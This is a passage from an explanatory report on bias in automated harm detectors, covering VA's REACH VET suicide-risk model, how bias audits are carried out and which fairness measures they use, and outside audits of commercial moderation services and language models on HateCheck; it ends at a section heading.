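Each month the model flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest risk at each facility, about 6,700 people nationally. A coordinator alerts each patient's doctor or mental health provider, who reviews the patient's care and contacts the patient. VA had good reason to try something new, since 72% of suicides were among patients who had reported no suicidal thoughts in response to a standard screening question.

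In May 2024 the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that VA's suicide risk model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. The model also treated being a white man as a sign of risk. It left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both of which VA researchers had linked to suicide among women veterans. *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), the investigation as published by The Markup, reports that about one in three women and one in 50 men tell VA they have experienced military sexual trauma. GovExec's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) reports that the charity Disabled American Veterans had warned in March 2024 that the model used male veterans as its baseline.

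Matthew Miller, VA's director of suicide prevention, said the agency had considered sexual trauma but found that it was not among the most powerful predictors. That may well be true for VA's patients overall, but only about 9% of them are women, so a predictor that matters mainly for women does little for average accuracy. A method that keeps only the strongest overall predictors will tend to drop it, even if it is one of the best ways to find women at risk.

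The investigation did not establish that REACH VET missed a larger share of suicides among women than among men. Male veterans die by suicide at a higher rate, so an accurate model should flag more of them. Without a formal records request, VA declined to release data on the flagged veterans. But results from a different model give some reason for concern. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, which studied a group that was 92% male, a model using only administrative data had an AUC of 56.6% for men and 49.4% for women, where guessing would give 50%. Adding information about patients' social circumstances raised these figures to 59.2% and 52.5%.

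#### What the revised version changed

VA replaced the algorithm with REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025, according to McCarthy. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and leaves out race and ethnicity. Removing race ends the direct advantage for white men in the ranking, but it does not correct for conditions that doctors never diagnosed.

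The developers used 650 predictors and data from 2016 to 2019 on more than 7 million veterans, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. The laboratory reports "equitable performance across demographic groups", but its summary gives no figures for women or any other group.

Adding predictors to a model may help less than retraining it on the people it missed. *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* compared the two approaches for veterans involved in the criminal legal system and found that retraining on these veterans helped more than adding predictors related to their legal involvement. The retrained model's false negative rate was almost two percentage points lower, enough to reach about five more patients a month, but it did not predict more deaths.

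The threshold for flagging patients also limits how much changing the model's inputs can help. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths overall and 82.4% among veterans involved in the legal system. Among VA users, 2,429 died by suicide in 2021, and at the overall rate the model would have flagged about 46 of them. Even if the model flagged men and women who die by suicide at equal rates, it would still miss nearly all the women. VA could reach more of these women by flagging more patients, but it would need more staff, and some coordinators already struggle with large caseloads.

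People the model misses lose help that seems to prevent some suicide attempts, though nobody has shown that it prevents deaths. VA's evaluation found that flagged veterans kept more appointments, were more likely to have a safety plan and made fewer recorded suicide attempts. Neither that evaluation nor a follow-up, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), found fewer suicides.

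### Abuse that doctors misread or never hear about

Doctors' suspicions can also lead them to miss harm in groups with good access to care. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites three studies, from 1985, 1999 and 2002, which suggest that doctors are more likely to report possible abuse if the child is Black and more likely to overlook it if the child is white. Practice may have changed since then.

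Suppose a hospital trained a model on diagnoses like these. Abused white children whose injuries were misdiagnosed as accidental would appear in the data as not abused, and some Black children with accidental injuries would appear as abused. If the records contained race or a proxy for it, the model could learn to rate the same fracture as less suspicious in a white child. A doctor who trusted the low score would have one less reason to check again for abuse.

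Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite evidence for the view that part of the racial gap reflects real differences in risk. In 2011, Drake and others found that racial differences in substantiated abuse largely match those in infant mortality, low birth weight and premature birth, outcomes that are hardly affected by doctors' suspicions of parents. But this match cannot show whether doctors judge the same injury the same way in Black and white children.

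Partner violence is especially hard to detect from medical records because doctors often learn of it only if the patient tells them. A detector trained on patients who had sought help would treat anyone who had kept quiet as unharmed. VA's figures on military sexual trauma suggest how many people this could affect. About one in three women veterans tell their VA provider about such trauma, but anonymous surveys suggest that more than two in three may have experienced it. If so, at least half of the affected women have no record of it, and REACH VET 2.0 cannot include it when estimating their risk.

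Women also have different reasons to keep quiet. When Kassy, the New York mother, told police that her child's father had assaulted her, caseworkers came to her door that night. A mother who expects the same may say nothing to her doctor, and a detector trained on medical records would then be more likely to miss her.

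## How a bias audit is carried out

A bias audit is a documented test of whether a tool's errors or effects differ between groups. Auditors choose the decision and groups to examine, obtain access to the tool, assemble test cases, identify each case's group and compare the results. If they find a gap, they look for its cause and report their findings. The tool's owner should then correct the tool and have it retested. The calculations are simple, but getting enough test cases is much harder, and getting labels reliable enough to treat as correct is harder still.

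### Who does the work

In an internal audit, an organisation's staff test a tool it builds or uses. In a commissioned audit, the organisation pays an outside firm to test the tool, as SA Health paid PwC to evaluate the care-home cameras. Independent auditors have no contract with the organisation and are often researchers or journalists. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that a regulator or a group of users can also act as auditor. The table shows the usual division of work.

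| Step | Internal | Commissioned | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose decision and groups | Audit team with the product team | Client and auditor, in the contract | Auditor |
| Obtain access | Audit team asks colleagues | Client grants what the contract specifies | Auditor uses a public interface, records requests or legal powers |
| Assemble test cases | Audit team, from the organisation's data | Auditor, mostly from the client's data | Auditor, from public or new data |
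| Establish group membership | Audit team, from internal records | Auditor, from the client's records or estimates | Auditor, from estimates or volunteers |
| Compute measures | Audit team | Auditor | Auditor |
| Look for causes | Audit team and engineers | Auditor, with the client's engineers | Auditor, as far as access allows |
| Report | To management | To the client | Usually to the public |
| Correct | Engineers | Client | Owner, if it chooses to |
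| Retest | Audit team | Auditor, if the client pays again | Auditor, if access continues |

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a detailed five-stage plan for internal audits. It illustrates the plan with an imaginary consultancy whose client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse.

In the first stage, scoping, the product team hands over its requirements and the ethical principles it has agreed to follow. The auditors write an ethical review and an assessment of the tool's likely social impact. They then record who built each part of the tool, interview those people and start a list of ways the tool could fail. For the abuse tool, false positives could overwhelm staff and separate families, and false negatives could leave a child injured or dead.

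In the third stage, the auditors collect documents. Engineers supply a "model card", which describes the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and a "datasheet" on where the data came from. The auditors check these against a list and can make the team write whatever is missing. Next they test the tool, for instance by giving it varied family profiles and changing details that correlate with race or social class. They rank each risk by how likely and how severe it is. Finally, auditors and engineers agree on a plan to reduce the risks. Raji and colleagues suggest that the consultancy might delay or cancel the abuse-detection tool at this point.

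An internal audit team can stop a tool before it harms anyone, whereas outside auditors usually examine it after launch. But internal auditors work for the company they are auditing, and Raji and colleagues warn that the audit can turn into reputation management.

Published standards and technical documents give all auditors some common ground. Standard 7003-2024 from the engineering association IEEE (2024) covers the choice of validation data and how to state the limits of the uses for which developers have validated an algorithm. ISO/IEC (2024) organizes its advice on reducing bias by stage of a system's life, from inception to disposal, and CEN/CENELEC's technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) describes ways to measure bias. The ISO/IEC and CEN/CENELEC publications are technical documents, not full standards, a distinction that Internet Policy Review's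 *Standardised bias?* draws about the material available for the EU's AI Act.

A European standard written for that Act is still a draft. The November 2026 version, which the German standards body DIN lists as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias but, as Ceccon and colleagues complain, does not specify how, so for now auditors make most of the choices themselves.

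### Choosing the decision

One score can inform several decisions. A child-welfare score may influence whether staff screen in a report, how urgently an investigator visits and whether a manager reviews the case, and the gaps between groups may differ at each point. Auditors therefore need to specify which threshold they are testing. They also need to decide whether to test the tool's output or what staff do after seeing it. The Tumbler Ridge case would have required the second kind of test.

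The choice of groups to compare matters just as much. An audit that compared only racial groups would not have revealed that REACH VET gave extra weight to divorced and widowed men. Raji and colleagues recommend including independent experts and people from marginalised groups in the early review, because engineers may not notice their own assumptions.

### What access adds

In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send inputs to a tool and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access because it yields evidence about the system itself. Black-box access can be enough for a large study. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries, without help from the providers.

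More queries may help an auditor measure a gap between groups more than access to the model's internals would. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, built 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups in their average predictions. They trained other models to act as auditors and estimate those gaps. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditor's model was reasonably large. Access to the classifiers' internal layers cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs. However, the classifiers were tiny, the data was artificial, and the auditors did not have to decide which predictions were right.

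In one test on US census data, auditors who saw a model's raw scores needed about a third as many queries as those who saw only its yes-or-no decisions, according to *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026).

Queries provide much weaker evidence if the company cheats. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues had a dishonest developer answer some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final predictions did no better than guessing at detecting this. With raw scores and all the internal layers, their average AUC rose from 50% to just under 70%. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* holds that black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the owner treats an auditor's queries like everyone else's.

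Even honest answers may not explain a gap. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares querying a model with two further kinds of access. "White-box" access lets an auditor examine and modify the model's internals. "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, such as its training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

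Inside access is often more useful than queries alone for auditing a harm detector. Queries can show that a filter over-flags AAE, but the auditor would need the training data to see whether AAE was missing or mislabelled. Records of who labelled the data and what instructions they received would help explain wrong labels. Staff can describe how they use the score, which no query reveals. Code can show whether the over-flagging comes from the model or from a word list applied before it.

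Companies resist this access because they fear it would leak trade secrets and personal data. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, much as financial auditors accept strict terms. They also quote Google's 2021 statement to the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Goyal and colleagues' first experiment partly supports Google's claim when the aim is to measure gaps, but not when it is to explain them. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* points out that outsiders cannot verify what a company reports about itself, which is a problem for auditors who rely on the company's documents.

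### How many test cases

A gap measured on one kind of case may not hold for another. Template sentences can show that a filter reacts to the word "gay", but not how many people's posts it wrongly removes from a particular forum. To measure that, the auditor needs cases that resemble the tool's real inputs. *P2NIA* (2025) describes access to the distribution of those inputs as a strong requirement that is often hidden in measures of group fairness.

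The auditor also needs enough cases from each group. With 200 harmless cases and a false positive rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.03

The measured rate will usually fall between 2% and 8%. If a second group of the same size has a true rate of 10%, a standard significance test will miss the difference about half the time. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many cases.

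Measuring a false negative rate takes many more checks. If 1% of cases are harmful, an auditor would have to check about 20,000 random cases to find 200 harmful ones.

An audit that looks at one trait at a time can miss a serious problem. Suppose the false positive rate is 8% for Black men and white women and 2% for Black women and white men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate averages 5% for each race and each sex, so comparing by race or sex alone shows no difference. Combining traits makes the groups smaller, however. Four racial groups, two sexes and three age bands give 24 combinations, and if an audit tests them all at the usual 5% significance level, about one will look unusual by chance.

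Labelling is often the expensive part of an audit, but statistical methods can produce more precise estimates from a small labelled set. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) use the labelled cases to predict the missing outcomes in a much larger unlabelled set, then combine the two. In audits of health records and medical images, this cut the variance of the estimates by about half, roughly what an auditor would gain by labelling twice as many cases. The method cannot correct wrong labels.

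### When nobody recorded race

Auditors also need to know which group each person belongs to. Hospitals and child-welfare agencies often record race, but people with no entry may differ from everyone else, a problem that *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) raises about health data. Leaving these people out of an audit can hide errors. In Coley's study of suicide prediction, the predictions for patients whose race was not recorded were among the worst of any group.

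Platforms usually do not know their users' race, and some organisations are not allowed to ask. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026), US credit law generally bars lenders from collecting this information except for mortgages, where another law requires it. The ban protects applicants from discrimination but also makes it harder to detect. Regulators therefore estimated borrowers' race in several car-loan cases, starting with Ally Bank in 2013.

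Their main method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Suppose 60% of people with a person's surname are Black and 40% are white, and the person's area is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black people and 3 in 10,000 of its white people. Multiplying 0.6 by 1 and 0.4 by 3 gives 0.6 and 1.2, so the chance that this person is Black is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or 33%. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, although relatives who share a surname often live near each other.

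Mistakes in these estimates of race can shrink the measured gap. If a tool flags 16% of Black families and 8% of white families, the true gap is 8 points. But if 20% of the families the auditor classes as Black are white, 10% of those classed as white are Black, and the mistakes are random, the measured rates are 14.4% and 8.8%, a gap of 5.6 points.

The mistakes are usually not random. The method is more likely to misclassify a Black family as white if the family lives in a mostly white area, and such families may differ from other Black families in income and in how often anyone reports them. This can make the measured gap too large. Xin and colleagues compared estimated race with North Carolina voters' self-reported race, using car-insurance premiums by zip code. Some measured differences shrank and others grew. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found with mortgage data that results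 can also depend on how sure the auditor must be before assigning someone to a group. Even accurate proxies for race can give inaccurate estimates of the gap, according to research reviewed in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

An audit that relies on estimated race should therefore report a range. Auditors of text detectors can sometimes avoid the problem by comparing dialects, but this measures how a tool treats AAE, which many Black people do not use online.

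### What each measure tells an auditor

Auditors mostly choose from five measures.

| Measure | What the auditor compares between groups | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of flag rates | Share of all cases flagged | Who gets the tool's attention? |
| False positive gap | Share of harmless cases flagged | Who suffers the false alarms? |
| False negative gap | Share of harmful cases not flagged | Who goes unprotected? |
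| Precision gap | Share of flags that are right | Is a flag equally reliable for everyone? |
| Calibration | Share truly harmful among cases with the same score | Do equal scores mean equal risk? |

The ratio of flag rates between groups is the easiest measure to calculate because it needs no labels, and New York City's audit rule for hiring software uses a similar ratio. For a harm detector it is only a starting point, because a ratio of 2 might reflect bias or a real difference in danger, and a tool with a ratio of 1 could still be flagging the wrong people in one group.

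Calibration matters most to staff who see the score itself. If a score of 15 means a 30% risk for white families and a 20% risk for Black families, a caseworker who treats all families with that score alike is too harsh on the Black families. But a calibrated score can still have unequal precision once an agency sets a threshold. If the threshold is a 30% risk, and most flagged families in one group have a risk of about 35% while most in the other have a risk of about 60%, flags will be correct far more often for the second group even though the scores are calibrated for both.

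The gap in false positive rates comes closest to measuring the burden on people who have done nothing wrong. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this for a sentencing rule that gives every high-risk defendant the longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the extra time. Likewise, if every flag leads to an investigation, a gap of 5 percentage points means 50 more investigations for every 1,000 harmless families in the group with the higher rate. If a flag leads to an offer of help, as with REACH VET, the gap in false negative rates is probably more important.

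Error rates can mislead when one group has more borderline cases. Suppose a filter flags 1% of the plainly harmless posts in each of two groups. In group A, 10% of harmless posts are borderline and the filter flags 40% of those, so the group's false positive rate is 4.9%. In group B, 30% of harmless posts are borderline and the filter flags 30% of those. Group B's false positive rate is 9.7%, even though the filter is more lenient with its borderline posts. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a guide to testing working systems, therefore advises auditors to estimate how strictly a tool or labeller treats borderline cases instead of relying on error rates alone.

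### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black people. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to receive a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups, which was also true of the data.

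Take a group with base rate *b*, and let *m* be the tool's false negative rate and *v* its precision. Out of *N* cases, the tool correctly flags *Nb*(1 − *m*). There are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong flags for every right one, so the number of false positives is *Nb*(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the *N*(1 − *b*) harmless cases gives Chouldechova's formula:

false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

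If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, the second and third factors are the same for both. The first factor is larger for the group with the higher base rate, so that group must have a higher false positive rate. Here is the result for base rates of 10% and 5%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful homes | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful homes flagged | 80 | 40 |
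| Harmless homes flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 4.2% |

An agency could equalise the false positive rates, but only by catching fewer harmful homes in group A or accepting lower precision in group B. If it lowered group A's rate to 4.2% and kept precision at 50%, the tool could catch only 38 of the group's 100 harmful homes. If it instead raised group B's rate to 8.9%, precision there would fall to 32%, and the agency would visit 44 more harmless families. In the COMPAS data, where 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, matching the false positive rates at equal precision would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to accept unequal precision.

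Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without any threshold. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let *x* be the average score of its harmless cases and *y* that of its harmful ones. Then

(1 − *b*)*x* + *by* = *b*, so *x* = (1 − *y*) × *b*/(1 − *b*)

Fairness seems to require the same *x* and *y* in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can then hold for both groups only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the tool never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to people who estimate risk as well as to software.

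Unequal base rates do not excuse every gap. Kim and colleagues' prompts had the same share of harmful cases in every dialect, so base rates could not explain why one filter over-flagged AAE. Where base rates do differ, an auditor can use the formula to check whether the gap is larger than that difference would require.

Free, open-source Python packages such as Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360, from IBM, can do most of these calculations. The auditor supplies the audited tool's outputs, the correct answers and each person's group. Fairlearn then computes the chosen measures for each group, or for combinations such as Black women, and reports the largest gap between groups. AI Fairness 360 has dozens of measures, including some that test the labels in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. Both packages also offer ways to reduce a gap, such as reweighting the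 training data.

The auditor must decide which groups to compare and which error is worse, because neither package can determine this. An auditor could run every measure, find that some show a gap and others do not, and still not know whether the system is biased. Both packages also count errors against the column of correct answers without checking whether those answers are right.

### When the test labels are biased

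A biased tool can pass an audit if the test labels share the bias of the training labels. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 harmless tweets in AAE and 1,000 in standard English, annotators wrongly labelled 200 of the AAE tweets offensive, and the detector learned to make the same mistake. It flags those 200, plus 40 of the other 800 AAE tweets. It also flags 50 of the standard English tweets, all of which are labelled correctly. An audit that relies on these labels would find a false positive rate of 5% for both groups, although the true rate for AAE is 24%.

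| | AAE | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled harmless | 800 | 1,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 50 |
| False positive rate in the audit | 5% | 5% |
| True false positive rate | 24% | 5% |

The audit finds no gap, although the detector flags harmless AAE tweets nearly five times as often. A better detector that did not flag the 200 tweets would score worse, because the audit would count each of them as a missed harm. Full access to the model would not help the auditor. Base rates come from the same labels, so the auditor might also conclude that AAE tweets really are offensive more often and attribute any remaining gap to that.

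The data used to test COMPAS record new arrests, not new offences. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, considered what would follow if white defendants had in fact reoffended as often as Black defendants, but the police had caught fewer of them. In that case, 12% of the white defendants would have reoffended without being arrested.

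For white defendants, the recorded false positive rate was 23% and the recorded false negative rate was 48%. Under this assumption, their formulas give a true false positive rate between about 4% and 29% and a true false negative rate between about 37% and 60%, depending on how COMPAS had scored the people who were never caught. Over most of that range, the gaps between Black and white defendants were larger than in the recorded data. Equal base rates would not necessarily have made the gaps disappear, although many people had explained ProPublica's findings as a by-product of unequal base rates.

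Fogliato and colleagues did not show that the true rates were equal. How much an auditor should distrust recorded outcomes depends on the type of harm. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests. In child welfare, records may similarly be less reliable for neglect than for physical abuse.

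#### Better labels and other outcomes

The most direct remedy is to have better-qualified people relabel a sample of cases. For posts that might be bullying, *Fairness On The Ground* describes having an expert in the platform's written policy judge a subset and treating those answers as correct. This reveals whether labellers apply the policy unevenly, but not whether the policy itself is unfair. The experts also need knowledge suited to the audit, so an audit of AAE needs experts who speak it.

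An auditor who has no clean labels can use software to look for suspicious ones. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests a method that compares the labels with a model's predictions and checks whether the disagreements cluster in one group. The method detected moderate bias in medical images, but it became less sensitive when the model had learned the annotators' systematic errors, as the detector in the tweet example had. Even a small set of clean labels gave more direct confirmation.

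Agencies can also test a risk score against outcomes that depend less on their own decisions, such as deaths, hospital treatment for injuries, or answers to anonymous surveys. But child deaths are too rare to give precise error rates, injury records can reflect doctors' biases, and an agency cannot match an anonymous answer to a family's score. Still, if a score predicts several outcomes with different weaknesses equally well for each group, that is much better evidence than agreement with the agency's own findings.

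When no better labels exist, auditors can at least calculate how much label error would overturn their result. If annotators had mislabelled 50 of the 1,000 harmless AAE tweets as harmful, and the detector had flagged those tweets too, the true false positive rate would be almost 10% instead of the 5% in the audit. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) offers a general method for these calculations. It also covers audits where only some outcomes are known, such as when an agency learns what happened only in the homes it investigated. Because the true amount of error is unknown, the method gives a range of results, and someone still has to judge which part of it is plausible.

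### From a gap to a retest

To find the cause of a gap, auditors often start by comparing similar people. Among COMPAS defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. The adjusted figure may understate the bias. If police arrest Black people more readily, a longer record is partly a result of that, and adjusting for previous offences removes some of the bias the auditor is looking for.

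An auditor can also test what causes the gap by changing one thing at a time. Rewriting a text in another dialect shows whether wording causes the gap. Retraining the model without a suspected proxy, or with corrected labels for one group, shows how much each contributes. An outside auditor can rewrite texts, but retraining requires the training data.

The report should state what access the auditors had and how they tested the tool. Casper and colleagues argue that readers cannot interpret the results without this information. A finding of no gap means little if the auditor saw only 200 cases that the company had picked. In Raji and colleagues' plan, the report summarises a longer file that records the main decisions in the tool's development, so that a later auditor can trace a fault to its source. They do not say how small a gap must be for a tool to be acceptable. Safety engineers set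 such limits for physical risks, but somebody would have to choose one for unequal errors, and a company auditing itself has an interest in a lenient one.

The owner then corrects the tool, and the auditor tests it again. The retest needs new cases because engineers who know the old cases can correct the tool's answers to them without changing much else.

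## Testing text detectors from outside

Companies such as Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer moderation services that score any text a customer sends them. Researchers can send texts too, so they have tested these services for bias without the providers' help. Most of these tests look for over-flagging and under-detection by comparing texts about different groups, whereas the research on African American English (AAE) compared texts written by different groups.

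Researchers mainly use two methods. In the first, they take texts that people have already labelled hateful or harmless, sort them by the group mentioned, and compare the service's error rates across groups. This works only if the labels are right and the texts about each group are equally hard to judge. In the second, called the identity swap, they change only the name of the group in a sentence and check whether the score or verdict changes. This keeps the difficulty constant, but it can fail when the new word changes the meaning. For example, a detector should not treat "black power" and "white power" alike, even though they differ by only one word.

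### The standard test set

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built the best-known collection of such sentences, *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. From this they listed 59 things a detector should be able to do, and kept 29 that they could test with clear right answers. Eighteen of the tests contain hate in different forms, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants", which is paired with "I hate immigrants". Some of the harmless sentences are counter-speech, which quotes or mentions hate to object to it.

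Most of the sentences come from templates with a gap for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence and others from the same template. This left 3,728 sentences.

Röttger and colleagues ran the test on two commercial services and two versions of BERT, an open language model. One version, trained on the 2017 tweet dataset, got only 35% of the template sentences about women right, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. The version trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets did worst on sentences about disabled people, getting 37% right. Since the two versions had the same architecture, the difference probably came from the training data.

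In December 2020, Perspective classified about 80% of cases correctly for every group. But it wrongly flagged 96% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die", more than 80% of the counter-speech and 72% of the reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group now use among themselves without hostility. A classifier can also be accurate overall but make unequal errors, as Sap and colleagues' classifiers did for AAE. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing one of their tests shows only that a detector lacks that particular weakness.

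### Five commercial services

In the largest outside test, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to Perspective, OpenAI's moderation tool, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They ran the main experiments in March and April 2024, repeated them that summer and got consistent results.

They used four labelled datasets. Civil Comments contains long online comments and HateXplain contains short posts, and the hate in both is mostly explicit. SBIC and ToxiGen concentrate on implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes or hints instead of slurs. One ToxiGen sentence links people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. A language model wrote much of ToxiGen. The table gives each service's false positive rate, then its false negative rate.

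| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | not given |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

The table omits OpenAI's error rates on ToxiGen because the published rates do not fit the published accuracy of 70%. Amazon and OpenAI had the most consistent results. Google flagged at least half of the harmless texts in three of the four datasets. The services generally missed far more implicit hate than explicit hate, and Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen.

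#### Which groups the errors affected

The services tended to over-flag texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. They also missed much of the implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people. They were most accurate on texts about women. The most extreme result came from Google's service, which flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

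Hartmann and colleagues then made nearly 35,000 swaps, each replacing a majority group's name with a minority group's. Scores usually rose, though only slightly for some groups. The largest and most consistent increases were for LGBTQIA+ people. The word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Latino terms often got lower scores than "white", which fits the services' failure to detect hate against Latino people. OpenAI's tool seemed the least biased in this test.

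The two methods sometimes gave different results. Google did badly on texts about Muslims, but swapping in Muslim identity terms had little effect on its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that Google was reacting to related words such as "Islam", which the swaps did not test.

To find out which words caused the errors, the researchers hid different words in the misclassified texts and measured how the score changed. Two of them then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. For four of the services, 15% to 27% of the false positives seemed to be neutral sentences flagged just for naming a group, compared with 6% for Perspective. Amazon flagged a sentence reporting a Pew survey on discrimination against Jews, mostly because of the words "Jews" and "discriminated".

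The reading also showed that some of the apparent errors came from wrong labels in the datasets. The two researchers thought that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's were in fact hateful, and that around a tenth of the texts the services had supposedly missed were harmless. The error rates in the table are therefore approximate, but labeling mistakes on this scale could not explain Google's result on texts about Jewish people.

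#### What the providers disclosed

Customers could learn little about these weaknesses from the documentation. Amazon and Microsoft gave no model date, performance figures or advice on setting a threshold. OpenAI gave a date and told customers to choose thresholds carefully, but did not explain how. Google named the underlying model, PaLM 2, and defined its categories, but told customers not to depend on the scores for "reliability or accuracy".

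Perspective was the most open. Jigsaw described where the training data came from, explained how to choose a threshold and reported an AUC of 97% to 99% on its own test data. The audit measured 97% on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw had published, but only 70% to 83% on the other three datasets. Amazon also reached 97% on Civil Comments. In *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier version of the audit, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer suspected that Amazon had trained its model on that data. A public test set becomes less useful as developers train on it, and HateCheck has been public since 2020.

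### The same sentence about seven groups

Large language models now do much better on HateCheck than Perspective did. In September 2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four of them: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones, was between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with about 69% for Perspective in 2020. MiniMax had trouble with counter-speech but still correctly labeled as harmless 84% of the sentences that quoted hate to denounce it, compared with 16% for Perspective.

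To compare groups, Wang and Song used the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in for all seven, and calculated each group's excess error:

excess error = group's error rate − average error rate of the other six groups on the same templates

They did this separately for the 325 hateful templates and the 96 harmless ones. Because the rest of the sentence is identical, any difference must come from the identity term.

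Hy4 missed about 9% of hateful statements about women, compared with roughly 1% of the same statements about other groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 points for GLM, while MiniMax missed only two of the statements about women. Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants 2.9 points more often.

Wang and Song asked the models to explain each verdict. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. It made this kind of switch in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women but caught it against other groups, and DeepSeek did so in 9 of 16 such templates. A model's explanation may not reflect what produced its verdict, so the explanations are weaker evidence than the error rates, but they suggest what an auditor should check next.

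#### A definition did not close the gap

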